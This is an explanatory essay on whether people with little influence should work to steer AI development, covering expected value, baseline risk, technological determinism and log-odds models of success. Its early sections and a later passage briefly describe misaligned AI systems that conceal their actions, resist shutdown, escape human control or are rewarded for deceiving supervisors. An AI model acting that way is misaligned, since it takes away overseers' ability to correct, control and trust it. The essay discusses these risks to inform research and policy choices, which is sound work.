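# Whether to try to steer AI development when your influence is very small

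## What small influence means and how to put a value on it

Steering AI development means deliberately trying to change how, when, by whom or whether people build advanced AI. It includes safety research, policy work and advocacy, on any scale. In November 2026, for example, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Most people who worry about AI have far less influence than a prime minister. A graduate choosing a career, or a donor with a few thousand dollars, can expect AI to arrive in much the same way whether they act or not. Whether it makes sense for them to try anyway depends on how small their influence is and how much the outcome matters.

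Much of the worry concerns loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control. The danger grows if systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Such a system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time. The evidence does not settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026)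 graded 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and is based on systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

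"Small influence" can mean a small chance of a large effect. A researcher might almost certainly find nothing useful, yet have a slim chance of finding the technique that keeps a dangerous system under control. It can also mean a near-certain but slight effect, as when an engineer improves a company's monitoring software so that it catches a few more faults each month. A vote has both kinds of influence. It has a tiny chance of deciding who wins, and it is certain to change the vote total by one, which parties may consider when planning their next campaign.

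When a catastrophe is all-or-nothing, a certain but slight change in its odds is the same thing as a small chance of a large effect. Suppose the engineer's work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%. The catastrophe still either happens or doesn't, and in all but about one case in 100,000 the outcome is the same as it would have been without the engineer. Work can have a slight effect on the outcome itself only when the harm comes in degrees, as with fraud or cyberattacks. Many people care about the difference between a certain effect and a small chance of a large one. Someone who would gladly give up a career to save 80,000 lives for certain may balk at a one-in-100,000 chance of saving 8 billion, although both save the same number of lives on average.

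### Baseline risk and the chance of making a difference

Baseline risk, often called "p(doom)" in online slang, is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if you do nothing. Estimates vary greatly with assumptions about AI progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the probability that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

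The chance of making a difference is the probability that the outcome is good with your effort and would have been bad without it. People often confuse this probability with the risk itself, and say that working on AI safety cannot be a bad bet because the risk is so high.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers them with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin that sends everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You put the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a "bajillion", a joke word for a huge number. The stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, a deal in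 which someone promises an enormous reward to get you to pay for a vanishingly small chance of it. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

The reply is no reason to hand over the wallet. The 50% describes what the coin will do, and the doubt was about what the stranger can do. A little arithmetic separates them:

*chance of making a difference = baseline risk × chance that your effort prevents the catastrophe, given that it was coming*

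For the stranger's offer, that is one half times one in a bajillion. Raising the risk of hell from 50% to 100% would double the result, which would still be absurdly small. Your chance of averting a catastrophe can't be higher than the chance that it would otherwise happen, but it can be far lower, even when the catastrophe is likely.

Thornley thinks a person's real chance is far better than the stranger's, and so does not conclude that AI safety is a mugging. The situation is still fluid, on this view, and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. Those connections are a reason to think that a route to influence exists, but counting them gives no estimate of how often a message gets through and changes a decision.

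Whether a high risk is a reason to act also depends on who is asking. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, one reader observed that people who cite a high baseline risk are usually thinking about what a society should do. If the risk is high, the United States, or the world acting together, can very plausibly reduce it. The argument for an individual to act needs the further premise that this person can do something about the risk, which is doubtful enough to need its own defence.

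Another reader in the same discussion tried to connect the two levels with a thought experiment in which a vast number of actions, each with a tiny effect, are together certain to save everyone from hell. Refusing each action because its effect is tiny would send everyone there. By the same logic, if 10,000 people each lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 in a million, and their contributions simply added up, they would together lower it by ten percentage points. This is a good argument that a small share of a large effort can be worthwhile. But it depends on the large effort existing and on the shares adding up, and the ten-thousandth person to join a field may well contribute less than the first.

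### Expected value and the cost of being wrong

The usual way to compare a small chance of doing a large good with other uses of a life is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, staying dry with free hands is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, because you stay dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, which is 4. Taking it is therefore the better choice, even though leaving it at home would turn out better if it didn't rain.

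In the coin story, the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but somebody who works on AI might also make matters worse. That gives four possible cases. The table uses a baseline risk of 10%, a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 4 in a million chance of causing one.

| If you do nothing | If you act | Cases in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 99,990 |
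| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 10 |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | 4 |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 899,996 |

If you do nothing, catastrophe comes in 100,000 cases out of a million. If you act, it comes in 99,994. The improvement is 6 in a million, which is the 10 minus the 4. The two large rows cancel, because in those cases your choice changes nothing. What remains, once you multiply by the stakes and subtract what the effort cost, is the formula for the value of steering:

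**net value = (chance of averting catastrophe − chance of causing it) × what is at stake − cost**

Once you have the chance of averting the bad outcome, you do not also need the baseline risk, though the baseline still limits how large that chance can be.

Suppose a person is considering a career in AI safety that would have a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe. Informal models such as *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* produce figures of roughly this size. If the stakes are the 8 billion people now alive, the career has no chance of doing harm, and its cost is set at zero for now, its value is 80,000 expected lives. This is an average over many such careers: one in 100,000 would save everybody, and the rest would avert nothing.

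| Chance of averting (in a million) | Chance of causing (in a million) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 12 | −16,000 |

The person in the last row is as able and well-meaning as the person in the first, and has the same chance of saving the world. But their chance of causing a catastrophe is a few millionths higher. That difference is far too small for anyone to observe, yet it turns the career into an expected loss of 16,000 lives.

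Raising the stakes does not help with this. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argues that 8 billion is too low a count, because averting a catastrophe also allows future generations to exist. It discounts each generation by the chance that something other than AI has wiped out humanity first. That may be right, and counting future generations could make the figures many times larger, but it would increase the loss in the last row by the same factor as the gain in the first. The stakes could also be smaller. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, near the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would put about 800 million lives at stake and reduce the 80,000 to 8,000.

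What a person gives up to work on AI has to be measured in the same units as the stakes, so it is natural to count the good they would otherwise have done. Suppose the alternative is a career in global health that saves 200 lives. Subtracting 200 from 80,000 hardly matters, but it matters a good deal if the chance of success is much lower than supposed. The two careers break even when the net chance of averting catastrophe is one in 40 million, and below that global health is the better choice. This calculation gives a tiny chance its full weight, which some philosophers dispute, though *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks.

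### Tractability

The chance of averting catastrophe is hard to guess directly. One way to estimate it is through tractability, which is how much of a problem a given amount of added effort removes. In 2014, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defined this formally as the percentage of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources (*ITN framework*). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls it "solvability" and, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, measures it as the fraction of a problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy and 1% where progress is slow.

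That range matters a great deal here. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the baseline risk is 10%, that 1,000 people work on reducing it, and that another 1,000 would remove a tenth of it. The risk falls by one percentage point, and each newcomer's average share is 10 in a million, the figure in the running example. If AI safety is a slow problem and the newcomers remove only 1% of the risk, the share drops to 1 in a million. Combine that with the same 4 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and the career loses 24,000 expected lives. (Early newcomers would probably do better than the average and late ones worse, if returns diminish.)

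So the 10, the 4 and the 12 are all assumptions, and each needs testing before anyone relies on the results. The research group AI Impacts notes that arguing from the size of the stakes alone works well for dismissing trivial matters, such as spending half an hour choosing a flavour of jam, but much less well for comparing two large causes when your effect on either is likely to be tiny. How easily people can influence a development matters as much as how much is at stake. The Industrial Revolution, for example, changed nearly everything about human life, but people at the time may have had no feasible way to improve its long-term effects.

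## Whether the course of AI can be changed at all

If nobody can change how AI turns out, the chance of making a difference is zero, and no stakes are high enough to justify a career spent trying. Strong technological determinism comes close to implying that nobody can change the outcome. It holds that physics and economic incentives determine which technologies people develop and in what order, whatever anyone decides. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, make the boldest recent case for it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) liken humanity to a stream running down into a valley. In their view, banning one technology or promoting another can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

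The founders argue that AI development will inevitably lead to the full automation of the economy. In their view, AI that helps workers will lose out to AI that replaces them, because a helper can do no more than its human has time for. Somebody with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. A country that declined to automate would quickly fall behind the rest, so they think the only choice left is whether to speed up the change or wait for others to make it. The founders, who end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, would speed it up because they expect it to bring great wealth and longer lives.

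Barnett and colleagues can consistently call automation inevitable and still advertise jobs working on it, because they never say that the date is fixed, and hiring people could bring it sooner. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago questions why they would recruit for something inevitable, and compares this to John Calvin's incessant preaching to convert people despite teaching that God had already chosen who would be saved. The weak points in Barnett and colleagues' case for inevitability are in its historical claims.

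### Simultaneous inventions and isolated societies

Barnett and colleagues take near-simultaneous inventions as a sign that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

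Whole societies converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years, yet both peoples had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, money, tax officials and standing armies. The founders conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find.

Near-ties between inventors are good evidence that inventors are replaceable. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Gray would have supplied the telephone. But near-ties are much weaker evidence that inventions arrive as soon as they can, because a list of ties leaves out inventions that nobody thought of for centuries. A writer in the magazine Asterisk, who has charted more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, agrees that each descends from earlier ones but found that some arrived very late. Glassblowing is about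 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Weavers had worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, according to *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey by Matthijs Maas of technologies that people delayed or gave up.

The Aztecs are also an awkward example. Drago notes that they put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs. The comparison also leaves out ships. Cortés crossed the Atlantic to reach the Aztecs, who had no means of making the trip the other way, and that difference mattered more to them than the street grids the two societies had in common.

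So the founders' claim of "roughly the same order" is too strong. The gaps are less encouraging, however, for anyone who hopes to stop AI. Probably few people were looking for the hourglass, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build more capable AI, and it is hard to imagine all of them overlooking it for thirteen centuries.

### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies, but argue that restraint works only when people lose little by giving the technology up. The United States could neglect nuclear power because it had coal and gas. Human cloning would take decades to give anybody an advantage, so its absence for a generation is little evidence that people can restrain more useful technologies. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, they argue, attempts to prevent it fail.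 Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, reaches a similar view of the British case. The ban covered the emigration of skilled workers as well as machines, and it did little to slow the spread of either. But Britain was trying to stop others from copying something that already worked. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Innovation tends to happen in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it typically doesn't move to another country. Copying is easier than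 inventing because the design already exists and everyone can see the benefits.

There are a good many cases of restraint, and most of them allow a determinist some reply.

| Case | What happened | A determinist's reply |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1978–2023 | No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023 | Other fuels did the same job |
| Firearms in Japan, for about 250 years | The Tokugawa shogunate suppressed them | Japan had little to fear from abroad |
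| Weather control, 1970s | Treaties ended Vietnam-era programmes | Its military value was doubtful |
| Biological weapons, since the 1970s | No country openly has a programme | The Soviet Union signed the treaty and carried on in secret |
| Nuclear weapons, since the 1940s | States abandoned most of their programmes | Several states built them anyway |

Drago objects that replies of this kind make determinism unfalsifiable, because whenever people forgo a technology, the determinist can say that its advantage was never decisive. That objection is fair if "decisive" is defined only afterwards, but the founders name nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, as a test in advance. The record on nuclear weapons is mixed. By Maas's count in Verfassungsblog, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. Only about ten countries have the bomb,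 far fewer than could build it.

Some countries stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, which counts against the claim that restraint always fails when a technology offers a decisive advantage. These cases are less helpful for predicting what will happen with AI, partly because some of those countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Also, if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, one developer who carries on may be enough to cause the harm.

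These cases also make it easy to overestimate or underestimate how much people's choices shape technology. Maas says that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw combustion engines as more masculine. Weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. But technologies that nobody built leave few records, so historians probably miss many cases of restraint. For centuries, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

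AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas lists long development with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and strong public aversion. AI is developed by many companies, which have paying customers at every stage. Other features make restraint easier. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that training a leading model takes a great deal of expensive hardware, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. The hardware is also housed in data centres, which a government can find more easily than laptops.

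That advantage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, observes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that companies keep publishing ways to train models across scattered machines. Nobody knows how much spread would make a halt infeasible, and governments might find out only after it had happened. If that is right, determinism could be false now but become true in practice some years from now.

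### What stays open if the destination is fixed

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that machines will eventually do all the work, those machines might or might not do what people want. The kind of catastrophe that worries safety researchers depends on whether people can control them.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger Keller accepts a good deal of determinism but responds to the image of the stream by noting that plenty of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, some of it miles above the sea. Keller also compares how British colonies became independent. In Keller's account, the empire was bound to end, but America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, and in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Although all of them became independent, how it happened mattered greatly to the people who lived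 through the partition of India.

The worry comes from Keller's determinism. If the way a society produces things shapes how it is governed, then governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may have little reason to treat them well. *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong essay that also accepts automation as inevitable, argues that the remaining choice is about ownership, meaning who controls the machines and who receives what they produce. Who builds advanced AI first matters for the same reason. Keller would prefer it to be liberal democracies with free elections and voters who understand what is coming.

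The design of AI systems is also still open. Barnett and colleagues cite the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately and both work like a camera. However, the vertebrate eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, which the octopus eye lacks. Similarly, equally capable AI systems could differ in whether anyone can inspect their reasoning or shut them down.

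One person can also affect events after a technology exists. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to launch a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges near his submarine. Neither man had any say in whether nuclear weapons existed, but each may have prevented their use. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide on a response, so it is uncertain what would have happened if he had reported an attack. These examples are of limited use in planning a career, though, because each man happened to be on duty when it mattered, and thousands of equally sensible officers never faced such a decision.

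Even the founders of Mechanize leave the timing open, and it is not obvious whether to speed AI up or slow it down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing is risky because nobody can undo an invention, while waiting delays the benefits. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Yet the paper describes a prominent 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments as premature, since larger models had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Keller also points to the lives that would be lost through delay, for example by keeping self-driving cars off the road.

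### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development is a strategy for people who doubt that they can stop a dangerous technology. They try to speed up inventions that protect against it, and to slow down dangerous ones where they can, so that the protection comes first. Drago traces the idea to *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The strategy is compatible with a fair amount of determinism, because people can follow it even if both kinds of invention will eventually arrive.

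A made-up example shows why the order in which technologies arrive could matter so much. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, and each year between the two carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through both years is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the risk is 9.75%. Bringing the defence forward or delaying the capability by one year reduces the risk to 5%. Bringing the defence forward by two years removes the risk, even though the same technologies are invented.

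Drago's best historical example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it while it was still too expensive to compete, because they could see the harm from fossil fuels, and it became cheap as production grew. A determinist may answer that this was an easy case because energy sources are substitutes. Drago thinks AI also has substitutes, such as tools that make workers more productive and systems that are superhuman in one narrow field. But Drago's argument relied partly on autonomous agents still being clumsy in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. The case for defences is stronger, because a better way of detecting cyberattacks doesn't have to outsell the AI that carries them out.

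Steering AI by speeding up protective technology requires that it be possible to do so without also speeding up dangerous technology. Drago says that nobody needs bigger arrows to make bigger shields. In AI the two are often harder to separate, and some safety research also makes systems more useful, which speeds up their development.

### How open the course looks in late 2026

The determinist argument relies on the claim that whoever slows down loses to competitors. Many people in the industry agree that this is the situation and want to change it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace together. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit makes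 a similar argument against Mechanize, that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent at present, but its ability to coordinate can change, and a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which of the possible technologies to develop.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. It took nine hours for the four biggest laboratories to back a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days before the essay, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left the industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The order of events can't show whether Coxon's resignation helped bring about the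 essay.

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued the companies on behalf of a proposed class of customers, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, so even a successful suit would leave those options open. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the work need not wait for one, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption.

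President Trump's position on AI regulation has shifted. In September he rejected the calls for regulation and blamed a "conspiracy", then announced within days that he was forming an AI task force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile, and none of them alone is a safe basis for predicting policy, but together they suggest that the government has not settled its position.

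Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes to secure during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judges that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to join. Amodei's second essay, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December 2026), proposes laws that would require testing and outside audits, along with a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development.

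Anthropic has also taken some voluntary steps, but the compact and the speed limit are still proposals. The early nuclear age is a reason to be cautious about them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control, but it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from that period that a new technology can briefly make ambitious agreements politically possible, though most of them fail.

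### How much a doubter should discount

Somebody can find determinism persuasive without being certain of it. Take the career from the running example, with its 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, and suppose that this figure assumes the course of AI can be changed. A person who is 90% sure that it can't should calculate:

*0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 in a million = 1 in a million*

This much doubt makes the career a tenth as valuable, but its value is still well above zero. As before, the figures in the table are based on 8 billion lives being at stake and the career having no chance of doing harm.

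| How sure you are that nothing can be changed | Chance of averting (in a million) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 80,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 800 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 80 |

The alternative career in global health saved 200 lives. To prefer it on grounds of determinism alone, you would have to be more than 99.75% sure that the course of AI can't be changed. The historical evidence doesn't come close to justifying that much confidence. But if an estimate already allows for the possibility that all efforts are futile, discounting it for determinism would count the same doubt twice.

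If nobody can change the course of AI, nobody can make it worse, so being 90% certain that nobody can change it also reduces a 4 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.4 in a million. The career is still worth 4,800 expected lives. But some people hold a lopsided version of determinism, in which it is easy to hasten AI and nearly impossible to make it safer. On this view, the chance of averting a catastrophe shrinks but the chance of causing one does not, so the career becomes an expected loss, as it did when progress on safety was slow.

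## How a small push changes the chance of a good outcome

If people can change the course of AI, most of them will change it only slightly. When an outcome comes in degrees, as the distribution of wealth, power or values does, a slight push still has a slight effect. If one campaigner's work raises poor countries' share of the wealth that AI produces from 10% to 10.001%, people there receive the extra money.

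Other outcomes are all or nothing. Suppose an AI system will permanently escape human control unless enough research is done on controlling it. Nobody knows how much is enough, and any amount from 0 to 1,000 researcher-years is equally likely. Each additional researcher-year then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that reaches the threshold, whether it is the first or the nine hundredth. Otherwise it makes no difference, because the total was already sufficient or still falls short.

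Each extra researcher-year has value because we don't know how many the job needs or how many the field will complete. If everyone knew that the job needed exactly 600 and that the field would complete 400, one more would make no difference.

### The logistic model

It is more realistic to suppose that thresholds near some best guess are the most likely, and that very easy or very hard problems are less so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested modelling this with a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails. (Christiano put the uncertainty in the quality of the research rather than in the threshold, but the mathematics is the same.) Call the total effort *x*, the effort that has an even chance of being enough *m*, and the spread of the uncertainty *s*. The chance of success is then:

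*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))*

The odds of success are P divided by 1 − P, and the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns out to be very simple:

*ln(P / (1 − P)) = (x − m) / s*

Each unit of effort adds 1/s to the log-odds, however hard the problem is and however much work people have already done. What it adds to the probability does depend on the starting point. For a small push that adds *d* to the log-odds, calculus gives:

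**gain in P ≈ P × (1 − P) × d**

Here is what a push of 0.1 achieves from different starting points.

| Chance of success before the push | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

A push of 0.1 is far more than one person could normally expect to give. The career in the running example, which has a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe when the baseline risk is 10%, is a push of about 0.00011. The same push would avert a catastrophe in 28 cases in a million if the baseline risk were 50%, but in only 1.1 if it were 99%. A given push becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 50%, then less valuable above that, because the catastrophe is increasingly likely to happen even with the push.

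*Success without dignity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, places the world nearer the middle of the curve than the bottom. It puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. It also points out that successful human projects often look messy up close, and that safeguards with many holes may still stop the threat that matters. Some of its optimism came from developers' limited use of reinforcement learning at the time, which can reward a system for deceiving its supervisors, but developers now use a great deal of it.

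All these figures depend on the shape of the curve. Howes notes in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020) that statisticians favour the logistic form largely because it is convenient, which is no evidence that the world follows it. The choice of curve matters most when the chance is close to 0% or 100%, so a confident pessimist can't ignore it, though someone who thinks the odds are close to even safely can. If a push adds 2.5 percentage points to an even chance on each of three curves, the same push adds about 0.1 points to a 1% chance on the logistic curve, nearly 0.2 on a normal curve, and about 0.0025 on a Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails.

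### What optimists and pessimists can agree on

Christiano liked log-odds because they help people with very different views of the risk talk to each other. Suppose researchers make an important breakthrough in understanding what AI systems know. An optimist might lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist from 99% to 98%. Both changes roughly double the odds of success, although the optimist's looks much larger in percentage points. In the table, one bit means a doubling of the odds of success.

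| Risk before and after | Odds of success before and after | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 4 to 1, then 9 to 1 | 1.17 | 10 |
| 99% to 98% | 1 to 99, then 1 to 49 | 1.01 | 1 |

They roughly agree about how much the breakthrough helped. What they disagree about is how much trouble the world was in to begin with.

Suppose you are trying to open a combination lock in the dark and can't tell how many dials it has. Someone tells you that the first digit is 3. That cuts the number of possible combinations by a factor of ten, which is 3.32 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten.

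Some good outcomes are all or nothing, like opening a combination lock. If you have time for only one guess, learning the first digit of a three-dial lock raises your chance of opening it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With ten dials, it raises your chance from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion, an improvement ten million times smaller. Each digit you learn also adds more than the one before. On the three-dial lock, the first adds 0.9 percentage points, the second adds 9 and the last adds 90. A safety technique that works only with others that nobody has found yet is like the first digit, and its value depends on whether somebody finds the rest in time.

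### Planning for the worlds where effort counts

A pessimist who isn't certain of being right should pay particular attention to the possibility of being wrong. Suppose you are 90% confident in a model that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of success, and give the other 10% of your credence to a model that puts the chance at 50%. A push of 0.1 is then worth:

*0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.009 + 0.25 = 0.259 percentage points*

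About 97% of the value comes from the model you think is probably wrong. If you averaged the two models first, you would get an overall chance of about 5.1%, and putting that number into the formula would give 0.48 points, nearly twice the correct figure.

This argument is misused when people forget that the hopeful assumption has only a 10% chance of being true. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, introduced by Tremlett (2025), David Manheim raised the possibility that if AI is easy to build and hard to make safe, everyone is doomed regardless, so people should concentrate on cases where things could plausibly go well. That is reasonable for one assumption, provided that you keep discounting for the chance that it is false. But hopeful assumptions tend to accumulate. If a plan needs three independent assumptions to hold,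 each with a 10% chance, all three will hold one time in 1,000. Even if the plan then gives a push of 0.1 from an even chance, it is worth only 0.0025 points. Equally strong work that helps under the gloomy model is worth 0.009 points, more than three times as much.

### Dignity and outs

In an April 2022 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making humanity's log-odds of survival the goal. He thought the chance of surviving advanced AI was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", which made it hard to stay motivated. He proposed helping humanity "die with dignity" instead, with each bit of log-odds counting as a unit of dignity. A project that raised the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% would earn one unit. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*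 (2022), reports hearing Yudkowsky make basically the same claims on other days.

Ladish is content with the "dying with dignity" strategy but finds the name depressing, since the phrase usually means accepting death. Ladish's suggested replacement, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. When a good player is far behind, limiting losses almost always fails, so the player works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plans for one of them to turn up. For AI, Ladish says, playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them, for example by searching for alignment methods or for policies that would slow a race.

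Readers replied that a Magic player can know what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well, so someone who stakes everything on the one way they can see may ruin others they never noticed. One reader added that doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few people with reckless plans could outweigh the good done by everyone else. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that such people tend to be bad at carrying out their plans, and that too few people were trying to make good ones. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their own motivation.

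Log-odds are a strange thing to want for their own sake. Howes considers using them as a target but admits to having no good case for it. Adding one bit doubles the odds. This raises a 0.001% chance of survival to 0.002%, saving 80,000 lives on average if 8 billion are at stake, but it raises a 50% chance to about 67%, saving 1.3 billion.

If you know where you are on the curve, this does no harm. Anything that raises the log-odds also raises the probability, so both measures rank projects in the same order. One of Ladish's readers suggested that people may even find it easier to judge which of two plans is more dignified than which is less likely to end in death, when both seem to offer no chance at all. The trouble starts when you don't know where you are. Go back to the pessimist with two models, and compare two projects:

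| Project | Average gain in bits | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 bit, but only if the gloomy model is right | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Adds half a bit, but only if the hopeful model is right | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The second project is the one to choose because it is nearly ten times better when measured in lives, even though the first is 18 times better when measured in bits.

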